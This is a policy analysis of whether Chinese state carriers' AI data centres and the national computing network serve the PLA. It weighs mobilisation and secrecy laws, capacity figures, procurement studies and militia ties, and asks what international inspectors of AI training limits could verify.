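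The law also creates a data system through which the state may collect and use data "closely related" to mobilisation. Hoffman adds that the draft extended older duties to hold reserves and give priority in supply to cover data and software as well as materials and equipment. These duties fall on organisations that develop, make or repair military goods, and on their suppliers. Computing power is not listed by name, but a carrier that rents accelerators to an arms manufacturer might still count as a supplier of equipment or technology.

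The register would interest inspectors because it might show which data centres the PLA would want in a war, but China would have strong reasons to withhold it. It would also be a poor guide to which data centres the PLA uses now. The surveys cover foodstuffs and construction materials too, so registration shows only that the army could use a data centre, as it could a grain store.

### Secret work on separate machines

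Other rules make it more likely that some military computing is separable. In January 2000, China's State Secrecy Bureau banned computer systems that handle state secrets from connecting, directly or indirectly, to the internet or other public networks. The rule requires physical isolation, which means separate machines and cables rather than just a firewall.

The State Secrets Law, revised in February 2024, keeps a similar ban with softer wording. It forbids connecting a classified system to a public network without the protective measures that official secrecy rules and standards prescribe. Many of those standards are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether they permit controlled links that the 2000 rule would not.

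If carriers and customers obey the strict version, no PLA unit can run a classified job on the accelerators the carrier rents out by the hour in the fourth and fifth halls, because customers reach those machines over a public network. The unit would have to use isolated machines in the sixth hall or in a PLA building. Military and civilian work would then run on separate clusters, which would help an inspector a great deal because she could check the cables for links between them. China would also have its own reason to allow this check, because a link between the sixth hall and the others would break its own rule.

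The rule separates networks but not buildings, power feeds or maintenance crews. The PLA has its own secrecy regulations, written by the Central Military Commission. Plenty of military work isn't secret. A laboratory could use commercial satellite images to train a model to recognise vehicles, or test logistics software with invented data, without handling any state secret. The 2024 law recognises "work secrets", a lesser category for information that isn't a state secret but would do some harm if it leaked.

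Isolation also does little to limit training for military use. A developer could train a model on ordinary data in the fourth hall, copy the weights to a disk and carry them into the sixth, where the army could add its secrets to the model and use it. Running the finished model can take very few accelerators, so the isolated hall would look too small to matter. Operators could obey the isolation rule and still do the largest part of a military project, the training that a limit on FLOP is meant to catch, on civilian machines.

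The same secrecy laws could keep foreign inspectors out. State secrets can concern the economy, science and technology as well as defence, so an official could classify the number of accelerators in a hall that has only civilian tenants. The 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law covers documents and data that concern national security, whether or not they are classified. A manager who opened the sixth hall, or just answered questions about it, could go to prison.

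Interviews with staff would have a similar problem. Article 11 of the mobilisation law forbids anyone to disclose state, work or business secrets learned through mobilisation work. A technician on one of the carrier's specialist teams might know how the army planned to use the building, but she would break the law by telling an inspector.

China could change this. Its secrecy law already has procedures for giving secrets to foreigners, and the legislature could pass an exception when it ratified an agreement. Chinese chemical plants now admit international inspectors. But the exception would have to be explicit and protect individual managers. Otherwise, a sensible manager would refuse access to anything they were unsure about, and the inspector might mistake caution for guilt, as American officials did with Iraq.

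### Aspiration or working system

Analysts disagree about how much military-civil fusion exists outside the documents. In 2021, Kania and Laskai described much of it as still aspirational. In their summary for CNAS, they nonetheless call the concerns legitimate and say that Chinese companies have several times acquired sensitive technology and quietly passed it to the military. They objected to loose claims about fusion. The Trump administration, for example, tried to ban TikTok partly on the grounds that it actively participated in fusion, but could show little evidence of harm to national security.

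Emily Weinstein, then at CSET, described the policy to a congressional commission in March 2021 as "a holistic approach to national development" (Weinstein (2021)). That fits the plans well and doesn't conflict with the sceptics' view, because a government can have a holistic plan and carry out only part of it. *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (Kania (2023)) calls fusion a "consequential component" of China's effort to overtake the United States. This is a judgment about how much the policy matters, and Kania could hold it while still thinking that officials had a long way to go.

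Hoffman argues that the system works. She says the law makes integration a continuous requirement, so a leading Chinese AI model, whatever its origins, is "a mobilizable asset". She is right about the law, but the category is too wide to help an inspector. If the state's power to mobilise a data centre made it military, no data centre in China would be civilian, and few in the United States would be, because the Defense Production Act lets the president require private companies to put defence orders first.

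The mobilisation system offers evidence for both sides. Thorne lists decades of trouble with it, including unclear chains of command, staff shortages, and civilian officials who neglected the work because they cared more about economic growth. He also reports that Beijing has set up mobilisation centres inside private companies and that high-tech firms in Shanghai supplied robots during the COVID-19 pandemic. He judges that China's leaders probably have moderate and growing confidence in the system. Richter and Rosen, in *China's National Defense Mobilization System*, add that as of 2018 the national mobilisation commission probably included the ministry that regulates the carriers and the agency that supervises state-owned companies, which would have let it seek a carrier's help through its own members.

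This evidence makes the sceptics' view of mobilisation in general harder to hold than it was in 2021. It is much weaker support for the claim that the army uses any particular data centre. A requisition order for one hall would be stronger evidence of that than all the laws together, but even an order might be the wrong thing to look for. A PLA institute that wants the sixth hall can rent it, as the bank rented the first, without invoking any of these laws.

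## How the state carriers' data centres and the national network are built

At least one of the three state carriers runs or has invested in data centres at each of the eight hubs in the East Data West Computing programme, so a tenant looking for a data hall has a wide choice. The carriers also run software that sends jobs from one site to another, sometimes to machines they don't own, and this software may matter more to an inspector than the buildings.

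### How much computing the carriers have

Companies and ministries measure AI computing capacity in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second, or 1,000 PFLOPS. EFLOPS measures the speed of computation, whereas the FLOP total of a training run measures the amount.

A chip's speed depends on the number format. FP16 stores each number in 16 bits and suits most AI work, while FP32 uses 32 bits and is more precise but slower. Nvidia rates the H100 at roughly 990 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 67 trillion in ordinary FP32. The same machines can therefore have a capacity about 15 times higher in FP16 than in FP32, so it is hard to estimate the number of chips from a capacity figure without knowing the format.

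| Carrier | AI computing capacity, mid-2026 | Format | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 112.7 EFLOPS | FP16 | Over 90% |
| China Telecom | 70.8 EFLOPS of its own, and over 118.8 under its scheduling platform | Not stated | 94% |
| China Unicom | No EFLOPS figure, but over 1.15 million racks | Not applicable | Over 74% |

The China Mobile figures come from its half-year results, as reported by 张雅琦 (2026) in *中国移动上半年营运收入同比下降1.1%*. The China Telecom figures come from 张益铭 (2026), in *中国电信2026年半年报*. The third carrier, China Unicom, counts racks (the cabinets that hold servers) in its own release, *中國聯通上半年算力收入升13%* (2026).

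China Mobile's computing capacity has grown quickly. MLex's *China's telecom giants step up AI-chip push as Beijing seeks tech independence* (2025) puts it at 29.2 EFLOPS (FP16) at the end of 2024, excluding leased machines. China Mobile reported 92.5 EFLOPS (FP16) in an April 2026 filing. The later figure may include leased machines, so the real growth could be smaller.

The carriers own a fairly small share of the country's AI computing. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS*, report the industry ministry's national total for the end of June but don't give the number format. If that total and the carriers' own figures all use FP16, China Mobile has about 5% of the total and China Telecom about 3%. The carriers matter more as landlords for other companies' machines. China Unicom counts each rack as 2.5 kilowatts, so its racks could draw 2.9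 gigawatts in total, though many hold ordinary servers. An agreement that covered only the carriers' own accelerators would miss the start-up's machines in the third hall, and probably most of the AI computing in China.

Even so, a small part of a carrier's capacity could break a training limit. If China Mobile leaves a tenth of its capacity idle, that is about 11 EFLOPS. Suppose the idle chips could work together at 40% of their rated speed, the same efficiency assumed earlier for the H100. A run of 10^25 FLOP would then take:

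10^25 ÷ (0.4 × 1.13 × 10^19) ≈ 2.2 × 10^6 seconds, or about 26 days.

In practice the idle chips are scattered over many sites, and nobody could use them all as one machine. But an inspector can't treat 90% use as proof that too few chips are idle for a forbidden run.

### The largest clusters and who makes the chips

China Mobile plans to have 100,000 accelerators by 2028, all Chinese-made, with a combined speed of more than 100 EFLOPS. MLex, which reported the plan, doesn't give the number format for that speed. It is almost certainly FP16, because the total works out at about 1 PFLOPS per accelerator, close to an H100's FP16 speed. It isn't clear whether the accelerators would form one cluster or several.

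Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, helped to build a China Mobile centre in Harbin that MLex calls the world's largest single-cluster AI centre, presumably meaning among telecom operators. Another Chinese designer, Biren, supplied a China Mobile centre in Hohhot. The winners of China Mobile's 2025–26 tender for AI machines sell servers with Huawei's Ascend chips.

China Telecom and Huawei built a cluster of Ascend chips in Shaoguan, in the southern province of Guangdong. Another China Telecom cluster opened there in April 2026 with 10,000 of Alibaba's Zhenwu chips, and the partners expect to expand it to 100,000, according to the Hong Kong financial news service etnet. MLex describes a state carrier's data centre in Xining, in western China, where Alibaba's chip unit is the main supplier and four smaller Chinese firms provide the rest.

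China Unicom says it is building centres with 10,000 accelerators each but does not name the suppliers. The Next Web's *China Telecom's $1.7bn server deal hands Huawei a big win* (2026) reports that most of the 87,000 servers China Unicom sought in 2025 used processors from the Huawei and Hygon ecosystems. These orders seem to have been for general servers, which do little AI training. China Telecom's order for 40,000 servers in June 2026 was also for general servers. The notices for that order did not name the processors, so an inspector who had only the purchase records could not tell exactly which ones had arrived.

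The move to Chinese chips makes it harder to count accelerators from outside. American officials can ask Nvidia, but not Huawei, how many chips it has sold to China. Inspectors would also have to recognise half a dozen designs and know how fast each one runs. The state is pushing this change through guidance from 2025 that new data centres with any state funding must use only domestic AI chips, according to Reuters' *China prepares US$295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*.

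### Eight hubs and ten clusters

In the programme's terms, a "hub" is a region and a "cluster" is a group of data centres within it, so one of these clusters may contain many clusters of accelerators. Most of the details below come from *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a study for the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS), an Estonian think tank.

| Hub | Data-centre clusters | Reported capacity in EFLOPS | State carriers | Some other investors |
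|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | 22.8 (FP32), 2024 | All three | Alibaba, Tencent |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | No total | All three | Huawei, ByteDance, Sugon |
| Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | 50.6 (format not stated), 2024 | Telecom, Unicom | Baidu, ByteDance, Pengcheng Laboratory |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | 55 (format not stated), 2024 | All three | Huawei, Tencent, Apple, China Construction Bank |
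| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | 18 (format not stated), 2024 | Mobile, Telecom | CloudWalk |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Over 110 (format not stated), end of 2025 | Mobile | Zijinshan Laboratory |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | 31 (FP16), end of 2024 | Unicom | Tencent, Baidu, Amazon Web Services |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | 50.6 (format not stated), 2024 | All three | Huawei, Bank of China, Agricultural Bank of China |

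This table is not a sound basis for ranking the hubs. Zhangjiakou may well have had more computing than Ningxia, even though its figure is lower (22.8 against 31), because its figure is in FP32. Hanso gives exactly the same figure for Shaoguan and Horinger, which may be a copying error. Comparing years is also risky. Hanso's national total of 268 EFLOPS for September 2024 is in FP32 and covers all kinds of computing, so it can't be compared with the 2,185 for AI alone in 2026.

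The hubs are nonetheless growing. Qingyang had no large server halls when it became a hub in 2021. It expects to pass 200 EFLOPS (format not stated) by the end of 2026, with 22 more buildings planned this year, according to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026). By March 2026 the eight hubs had more than 80% of the country's AI computing, so inspectors could cover most of the declared capacity by visiting eight regions.

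### Shared ground

Within the hubs, customers with very different needs build next to each other. *Energy and AI Coordination in the 'Eastern Data Western Computing' Plan* (Stokols, 2025) describes the area outside Hohhot that includes the Horinger cluster, where China Telecom began building in 2011. China Mobile opened a very large site nearby, and three national banks, Huawei and the cloud company UCloud planned their own. By June 2026, more than 30 data centres were under construction within a three-kilometre radius, according to Xinwen Lianbo's *A Rapidly Expanding Computing Network Set to Create Millions of Jobs* (2026). In Huailai, a county close to Beijing, Tencent and all three carriers have data centres.

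These are neighbouring buildings, and most presumably have their own fences. The Alibaba cluster at Shaoguan is shared much more closely. It is in a China Telecom data centre and uses Alibaba's chips and cloud software. Small businesses can buy time on it by the accelerator and by the hour, and the partners expect research institutes and government departments to use it as well. It closely resembles the fourth and fifth halls of the hypothetical data centre, and an inspector couldn't learn who uses it from a list of the companies that own it.

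Local government is sometimes a customer too. Qingyang's city government runs a DeepSeek model on local machines for public services. Hanso reports that the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps was responsible for 37 data centres in Xinjiang in 2025, with ten more under construction. The Corps is hard to classify as an owner because it runs farms, companies and whole towns but also has a paramilitary role. One of its projects, near the border with Kazakhstan, has a planned capacity of 5 EFLOPS (number format not stated). Negotiators would have to decide whether sites like this are civilian before anyone could inspect them.

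A data centre's proximity to troops is poor evidence that the military uses it. Stokols notes that Zhangjiakou, a historic garrison for Beijing, still hosts the PLA's 82nd Group Army. The city also has wind power, cool weather and a very large customer in nearby Beijing, which are sufficient reasons to put data centres there.

### How the network schedules a job

Suppose a start-up in Shanghai wants 1,000 accelerators for ten days to train a model.

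Data centres have to register their computing resources before a job arrives. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), issued by the industry ministry (MIIT) and five other bodies, calls for a common system to identify computing resources and authenticate identities. The ministry and the provinces would test it on their own platforms. For a scheduler to use an entry, it would need to include at least the location, chip type and spare capacity.

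The scheduler then matches the job to a site. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling platform, told People's Daily that the choice depends on how urgent the job is, which chips it needs and what the customer will pay. Training can tolerate delays that remote surgery can't, so the start-up's job would probably go west, where electricity is cheaper.

Next, the start-up sends its data and code to the chosen site. Sending 10 terabytes over a rented line of one gigabit per second takes about 22 hours. The data may take an indirect route. According to Hanso, traffic from Qingyang to the east goes west to Lanzhou and then back through Xi'an.

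The site loads the job onto free accelerators and runs it. These are usually all in one place because they have to exchange results constantly. A signal takes as little as 4 microseconds to cross the Alibaba cluster at Shaoguan, but the average delay between China Mobile's computing sites is just under 12 milliseconds, about 3,000 times as long. China Unicom nevertheless says it has trained models across regions, on different makes of chip, at production scale, though it does not say how large the models were or how much slower the training was.

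Finally, the operator meters the job and sends a bill. Shaoguan's rates are per accelerator-hour, so the start-up would pay for 240,000 accelerator-hours. The operator needs to know how much computing the customer used, but not what the model was for.

### How much of the network exists

The carriers already do much of this on their own platforms. If the figures use the same format and count the same kinds of machine, China Telecom's Xirang platform manages at least 48 EFLOPS more than the company owns, so it can schedule jobs on other organisations' computers. China Unicom has a similar platform called Xingluo. In May, China Mobile's chairman promised unified management and scheduling of different kinds of computing, according to etnet.

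National officials can monitor far more computing than they can control. Pengcheng Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in Shenzhen, runs a test platform that shows how much computing capacity each region has and how busy it is. By June 2026 the platform covered 1,370 EFLOPS (format not stated) at all ten clusters and some places outside the hubs. People's Daily put this at about 72% of China's AI computing. It is 63% of the ministry's total for the end of June, but capacity was growing so fast that both percentages could be right for different months.

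National job scheduling is at an earlier stage. Researchers at Pengcheng are still developing what one of them called a command-and-control centre for large computing tasks. Zhang Huawei said it was still undecided whether the country needs a single scheduling authority and how the data centres' owners would share the proceeds. An inspector today would deal with several carrier platforms and a national dashboard, rather than one computer that assigns every job in China.

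Under the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030), the government aims to extend East Data West Computing, build computing infrastructure at several levels and establish the national network. The National Data Administration, the agency in charge, plans to run pilots by 2026, cover large and medium-sized cities by 2028 and finish the main infrastructure by 2029.

In June 2026 Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that officials were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on linked data centres over five years. China Mobile, China Telecom and other state firms would operate most of them, and at least 80% of the technology would be Chinese. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the plan was at an early stage and could change. Avcioglu (2026), in *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push*, noted on 9 June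 that neither the state planning agency nor the finance ministry had announced such a programme.

China Unicom has since given some support to part of the story. Bloomberg's sources said the plan belonged to a wider programme called "Six Networks". In an August release, China Unicom said it was carrying out that programme by expanding its computing network, but it did not mention 2 trillion yuan. If the plan goes ahead as described, the carriers' share of the country's AI computing would rise sharply. Bloomberg says nobody has explained how the network would work alongside the private data centres of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

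### Empty racks, mismatched chips and costly lines

The network's planners have to work with data centres that local governments have already built, many of which are underused. Hanso, citing a Beijing industry association, reports that only 34% to 41% of racks were in use at Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei. Local officials had built data centres to attract subsidies, without enough customers to fill them, and many western sites stored data rather than processing it. Some Chinese analysts renamed the programme "Eastern Data Western Storage". Many data centres ran at 20% to 30% of capacity, according to a 2025 Reuters report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*.

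The carriers' figures for 2026 look very different from the earlier ones but don't contradict them. The share of racks in use doesn't determine how busy the installed machines are, and demand for AI rose steeply between the two sets of figures. The 34–41% figure dates from May 2025 and describes three clusters, so it is no guide to how busy a carrier's accelerators are now. Empty racks matter to inspectors because an operator with spare power and space can install new machines between visits without constructing a building that would show up in satellite images.

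The make of chip also limits where a job can run. Software written for Nvidia's chips doesn't run on Huawei's Ascend chips without substantial changes, and Tom's Hardware concluded that a single seamless cloud was impossible. China Unicom claims to have trained models across different chips, so this may no longer be strictly true, at least for an operator prepared to do the engineering. Most customers probably still stay with one kind of chip. This helps an inspector, because a job that left an Ascend cluster would most likely have gone to another Ascend cluster.

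Hanso puts the rent of a long-distance one-gigabit line at about 160,000 yuan a month, which can be three-quarters of the total cost of some computing jobs. Cheap western electricity hardly matters to customers running those jobs. Xinwen Lianbo reports that the east–west fibre network is struggling to keep up with the growth in computing, but also that China Telecom is laying cables with 16 times the capacity of the previous generation. The cost barrier will therefore probably shrink, and it would not stop a government that badly wanted to move a job.

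### What this does to an inspection

A visit to one site proves less the faster the operator can move a job elsewhere. For a model with 100 billion weights, a saved copy of a half-finished training run needs roughly 14 bytes per weight, or 1.4 terabytes. A ten-gigabit line could carry that in about 19 minutes. If the other site already had the training data and suitable chips, the operator could move a forbidden run there before an inspector got inside.

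Visiting more sites would help only if the visits were simultaneous, because otherwise the run could always be at another site. A record of what every site was doing at a given moment would be better, and the Pengcheng platform is meant to collect something close to that.

The system that moves jobs around needs records to work, and an inspector could use them without reading any customer's code. The register lists the capacity each site has reported to the Chinese government, which the inspector could compare with what the site declared under the agreement. The scheduler's log should show where a job ran. The meter is perhaps the most useful. A run of 10^25 FLOP on chips like the H100 takes about 6.9 million accelerator-hours, nearly thirty times what the Shanghai start-up bought. A customer that large would stand out, although a careful cheat could divide the job among many accounts.

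These records have serious gaps. More than a quarter of China's AI computing was outside the Pengcheng platform in June. When a customer rents racks and brings its own machines, the carrier can meter the electricity but not the computing jobs. A manager at a local data investment company said renting out racks was still the main business at Zhongwei's data centre. If PLA units keep classified work on isolated machines, as the secrecy rules require, that work will not appear in a shared scheduler's log either.

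China would also have to share the records, and inspectors would need some way to check them against the machines. Access to the whole platform would give inspectors a live map of the country's computing, which would reveal far more than a visit to one data hall. It would be easier for China to share records from a few declared sites, covering an agreed period.

### Does the network serve the PLA?

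Hanso's study is the most direct attempt to connect the network to the armed forces, but the strength of its claim varies. A quotation set in large type says that the infrastructure already "enables complex joint operations on the battlefield". On its own, this suggests that Hanso found the PLA using the network. The sentence it summarises says only that AI increasingly enables such operations, and that this shows the range of tasks the network's computing "might be used for". The source for that sentence is a Chinese military article about the combat uses of generative AI.

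Hanso is also cautious about military use, concluding that the programme "may provide" the computing to develop military AI and "can offer" what the PLA needs to analyse a battle in real time. Hanso's evidence that the PLA wants AI is reasonable. The PLA buys it, recruits graduates who have studied it, and publishes articles arguing that the side with more computing will have the advantage. But one of those articles dates from November 2021, three months before the programme began, so it can't show that the PLA uses the programme's computing.

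Hanso also points out that several investors, including all three carriers, are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and concludes that the data centres are "highly likely" to have a "dual-use nature". This is probably right but a modest claim, because almost any data centre with accelerators could do both civilian and military work. Hanso identifies only civilian users: DeepSeek at Wuhu, the city government in Qingyang and a system in Changsha that monitors hygiene at rice-noodle stalls.

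Hanso names no PLA unit, contract or job on the network. Some may still exist, since the PLA would have little reason to advertise them and a unit that rented racks might never appear in the scheduling system. So far, there is good evidence that the network could serve the PLA, but not that it already does.

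## Military contracts, militia units and company blacklists

When a PLA unit buys something openly, it usually publishes a notice naming the winning bidder. Procurement records are therefore a sensible place to look for evidence of whether the army rents civilian computers, and researchers have read thousands of them. Others have traced who owns China's AI data centres and which companies staff militia units, and the American government has blacklisted all three state telecom carriers. Companies have many ties to the army, but those ties are rarely evidence of what runs in a particular data hall.

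### Who sells AI to the PLA

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, CSET, 2025) covers 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers ran a keyword search, then sorted the results in two ways, by checking titles against longer keyword lists and by having a language model judge each notice separately. A person settled any disagreement between the two. The researchers also used the model to extract the winner, the price and up to three bidders, and checked some of this by hand. Their broad definition of "AI-related" includes drones, translation software and virtual-reality trainers as well as chips.

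Of the 1,560 contract winners, 338 had won at least twice. These were sorted by what each discloses about its owners, and a subsidiary's contracts were counted as its parent's.

| Type of repeat winner | Number | Total value of contracts | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that report no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
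| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

Firms that report no state ownership are by far the largest group, but they received only about 26% of the money, while state-owned companies received 63%. These shares are rough because between 21% and 36% of the contracts in each group give no price. The five state-owned companies that McFaul and colleagues single out as top winners are all arms manufacturers, led by the military electronics group CETC with 90 contracts. The PLA therefore buys AI from many different civilian firms, but its traditional suppliers still get the big orders.

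The classification relies on what companies disclose, so it can miss ties to the state. iFlytek Digital, the most successful firm in the first group, won 20 contracts. It used to belong to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company with links to the state's Chinese Academy of Sciences. iFlytek sold its shares in 2021, but the new owners included iFlytek executives. McFaul and colleagues accept that many firms in this group almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

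The contracts are also small. The 2,090 notices that give a price add up to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. At around $27,000 per chip, a common price at the time, the average contract would have bought nine or ten H100s, too few to train a frontier model. However, the sample contains only public notices, and McFaul and colleagues think it almost certainly understates what the PLA buys. They add that a firm that does well in public tenders may go on to win contracts the PLA never advertises.

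The study is badly suited to identifying carriers that rent data-centre halls to the PLA. The first keyword list has no term for hosting, racks or leased lines. A later list, used to mark titles as unrelated to AI, includes "communication", "optical cable", "equipment" and "maintenance". One list or the other would probably have filtered out a contract to connect a barracks to the internet, or a lease on the sixth hall of the hypothetical data centre. These filters are reasonable in a study of AI suppliers, but they mean the sample can't show how often the PLA rents space from carriers.

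PLA units presumably buy phone and internet service from the carriers, since few other companies in China could provide it. A notice for such a contract would prove that the carrier has a military customer, but not that the customer uses an AI data centre, because a unit can rent a fibre line without renting computing power. None of the contracts that McFaul and colleagues describe identifies the data centre where the work is done.

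### Sixteen chips and ten million core-hours

A request for proposals, which a unit publishes before it buys, gives more detail than an award notice about what the unit wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), CSET's follow-up to its first study, examines thousands of these requests from the same two years, concentrating on command, communications, intelligence and targeting. A request is evidence only of demand, since the unit may never have found a supplier.

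In April 2026 two of the same researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, reported in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that the PLA had made hundreds of requests since 2023 for advanced American-designed AI hardware. Most of the requests they reviewed were for chips that the requesting unit would install on its own premises. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors.

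Sixteen chips can do useful military research, but they are no threat to a limit on large training runs. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, they would need:

10^25 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^9 seconds, or about 50 years.

If most PLA demand looked like this, an agreement that limited only very large runs could leave such laboratories alone. But the PLA would be least likely to advertise a very large purchase.

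Several requests were for computing time on someone else's machines, which is much closer to the shared data centre problem. In July 2024, a PLA unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a physical supercomputer cluster, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. A core-hour normally means one core of an ordinary processor working for an hour, so the request amounts to about 1,140 cores running for a year. At 64 cores per server, that would take 18 servers, or a few racks.

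This is the best evidence in these studies that PLA units look for computing outside their own buildings. McFaul and Bresnick do not name a supplier or a site. A carrier, a university or a national supercomputing centre could have won the contract, or it may not have been awarded at all. They also say they cannot estimate from public documents how widely the PLA uses American chips.

The two CSET researchers argue for tighter export controls, and their examples suit that purpose. Their finding that most requests were for chips on the unit's own premises is still useful here. It fits the secrecy rules, which push classified work onto isolated machines, and it suggests that much military computing may already be physically separate from the carriers' rented accelerators.

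### A model the army can download

The PLA can also benefit from a civilian data centre without becoming its customer. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, releases models that anyone can download and run. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a defence think tank in Washington, found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period that asked for tools based on these models. The PLA's procurement site publishes around 25,000 notices a day, so this is a tiny share of its buying.

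The exact number is uncertain. Cheung read several hundred tenders, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025), but Reuters could not verify every one. Reuters' own search found about a dozen tenders from PLA-affiliated organisations that mentioned DeepSeek (Taiwan News, 2025). Even the smaller figure is enough to show that the army wants the models, but the tenders don't show how many it has in use.

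Private companies won most of the contracts. Cheung and Lau describe one of these companies in detail, Shanxi 100 Trust, which comes from a coal-mining province and has clearance for classified projects. It has sold the PLA and other defence bodies tens of millions of yuan worth of AI hardware, built mainly with Huawei's processors and Ascend chips. Because these are sales of machines, the buyer can keep them on its own premises.

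Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology like DeepSeek partly because it can run close to where the data is collected, for instance on a vehicle that has lost its connection to headquarters. But specialists at a PLA artillery academy found that the largest model was too big for small drones, and that a smaller one sometimes proposed overly aggressive targets. Much of the enthusiasm comes from conference papers, and Cheung and Lau call adoption "nascent".

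A company could still train an open model in a shared hall, such as the fourth, and an army engineer could then install a copy on an isolated machine in another province. The hall would have no military tenant or contract, and a more intrusive inspection would probably find nothing. If the army's later use of the model were enough to make the hall military, any data centre where a popular open model was trained would also count as military.

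### The owners of 207 data centres

Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) starts from the data centres instead of the contracts. Strider is an American company that sells intelligence about foreign organisations, and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a non-profit that promotes American competitiveness in AI. They identified 207 Chinese-owned AI data centres, 106 operating and 101 only announced. Two are abroad, in Jakarta and in Pasig in the Philippines.

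They then listed 318 organisations that owned, operated or supplied AI technology to these sites, and added the companies' direct parents to reach 856 organisations. Of these, 88 had at least one documented tie that worried them:

- 59 had ties to the PLA, for example as registered suppliers
- 53 had ties to the defence industry, for example through sales to state arms groups
- 29 had ties to organisations under American restrictions, such as a shared owner or a customer relationship

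(Some organisations appear in more than one group.)

About 10% of the organisations had a known tie. The share of data centres with a tie could be different, because a carrier with an interest in twenty sites counts once, and so does a city-owned company with an interest in one. A tie may also belong to the parent company of a firm that only supplied the software. However, Chinese procurement can be so secretive that the lack of a documented tie is only weak evidence that there is none.

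Data-centre owners don't stand out among Chinese AI organisations either. Strider and SCSP ran a similar check on more than 2,000 companies with AI products on a government register and found ties for 208, also about 10%.

The first group is partly circular, because Strider and SCSP count an organisation as having PLA ties if the US government has called it a Chinese military company. Citing their figure of 59 and then the Pentagon's list as separate confirmation therefore counts some of the same evidence twice. The underlying data is also Strider's own product, which makes it hard for outsiders to check, and Strider has a commercial interest in clients worrying about such ties. The work still deserves consideration, since few others have tried to map these owners.

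Joint research with a military institute also does not show that a company rents data halls to the military. Twenty-five of the 318 direct stakeholders had published AI research with a PLA-affiliated institute since 2017. China Telecom did so in 2025, with the National University of Defense Technology, on a method for training software by trial and error. But it has also published AI research with American, British and Australian organisations, and those papers are not evidence that it rents halls to the US military.

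Two case studies come closer to describing a single site. The Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center opened in 2022 in the south-western province of Sichuan. Huawei and two state-owned companies set it up for about $1.5 billion. The centre advertises "smart military" services, including drone development, database management for the armed forces and visual analysis of data for combat.

This advertisement is better evidence than a tie between companies, because it concerns a specific site and what its operator wants to sell there. But a centre with spare capacity may advertise services that the military never buys, and Strider and SCSP cite no PLA contract in their account of the centre. They do list 49 foreign software packages in use there as of 2023, including some for fluid dynamics and electromagnetics. An inspector could learn a little from such a list, though carmakers and missile designers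 both need to simulate airflow.

The other case is a computing centre on the seabed off Hainan, an island province in the South China Sea. One of its investors, Highlander, has been under American sanctions since 2022. Another, Sinnet, is a registered PLA supplier. However, Strider and SCSP describe an ordinary use for the centre, running DeepSeek-based assistants that can handle about 7,000 conversations per second. They say only that the owners' affiliations "may have implications" for what the centre does. Sinnet's cloud business in China also relies on an American provider. If part-ownership by a PLA supplier were enough to make a site military, the same label might extend to sites used by that American company's Chinese customers.

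### Repair platoons at the phone company

Some companies are tied to the military through their staff instead of their sales. China's militia is made up of civilians who keep their jobs, train part-time and answer to both local government and the PLA. In *Mobilizing Cyber Power*, a study for the American security company Margin Research, Green (2025) examined 136 militia units that work on computer networks. He pieced together information about them from military journals, local news and mobilisation documents.

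Universities and state-owned companies have traditionally supplied most members of the militia units. Communications support units typically come from large telecom companies such as China Telecom and China Unicom. Green describes three kinds of militia unit. The "standing" kind draws on telecom operators, regulators and large technology companies, and its members keep civilian networks running and repair them after an attack. Other units can reinforce the PLA's own hackers, although most do support work.

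In a 2022 letter, officials in Qihe, a county in Shandong province, said they had to form a "network equipment maintenance platoon". They asked the local China Mobile branch for help because a survey of local resources had found that it met the requirements. A photograph shows the recruits reporting for duty. The letter links the surveys of defence potential to a particular carrier branch, which the mobilisation law alone could not do.

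The units are small. One telecom support platoon in Shandong had sixteen members, eleven of whom repaired equipment. In a district of Hanzhong, a city in central China, only 29 of 1,033 militia members had jobs in network attack and defence. Local officials sometimes recruit a unit from several employers to avoid taking too many specialists from any one of them. One such unit had ten people from China Telecom, ten from Tietong, a broadband company owned by China Mobile, and others from the police and local colleges.

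Green warns that his evidence is a snapshot, because local officials create and disband units at short notice. He found 136 units, but this is not an estimate of how many exist. His map shows most of them in rich coastal provinces, where the engineers live, and relatively few in places such as Xinjiang and Tibet. That pattern may also reflect which local governments publish the most news.

A militia unit ties a carrier's staff and its wartime role to the military, but not its halls or its computing jobs. The technician who looks after the fifth hall may have orders to repair army communications in a war, but that doesn't make the bank's machines in the first hall any more military. The Qihe letter is about maintaining network equipment and doesn't mention AI. To reassure both governments, the carrier could give inspectors a list of staff without militia duties and use only those staff as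 escorts. China might refuse even this, since the list would largely reveal who is in the militia.

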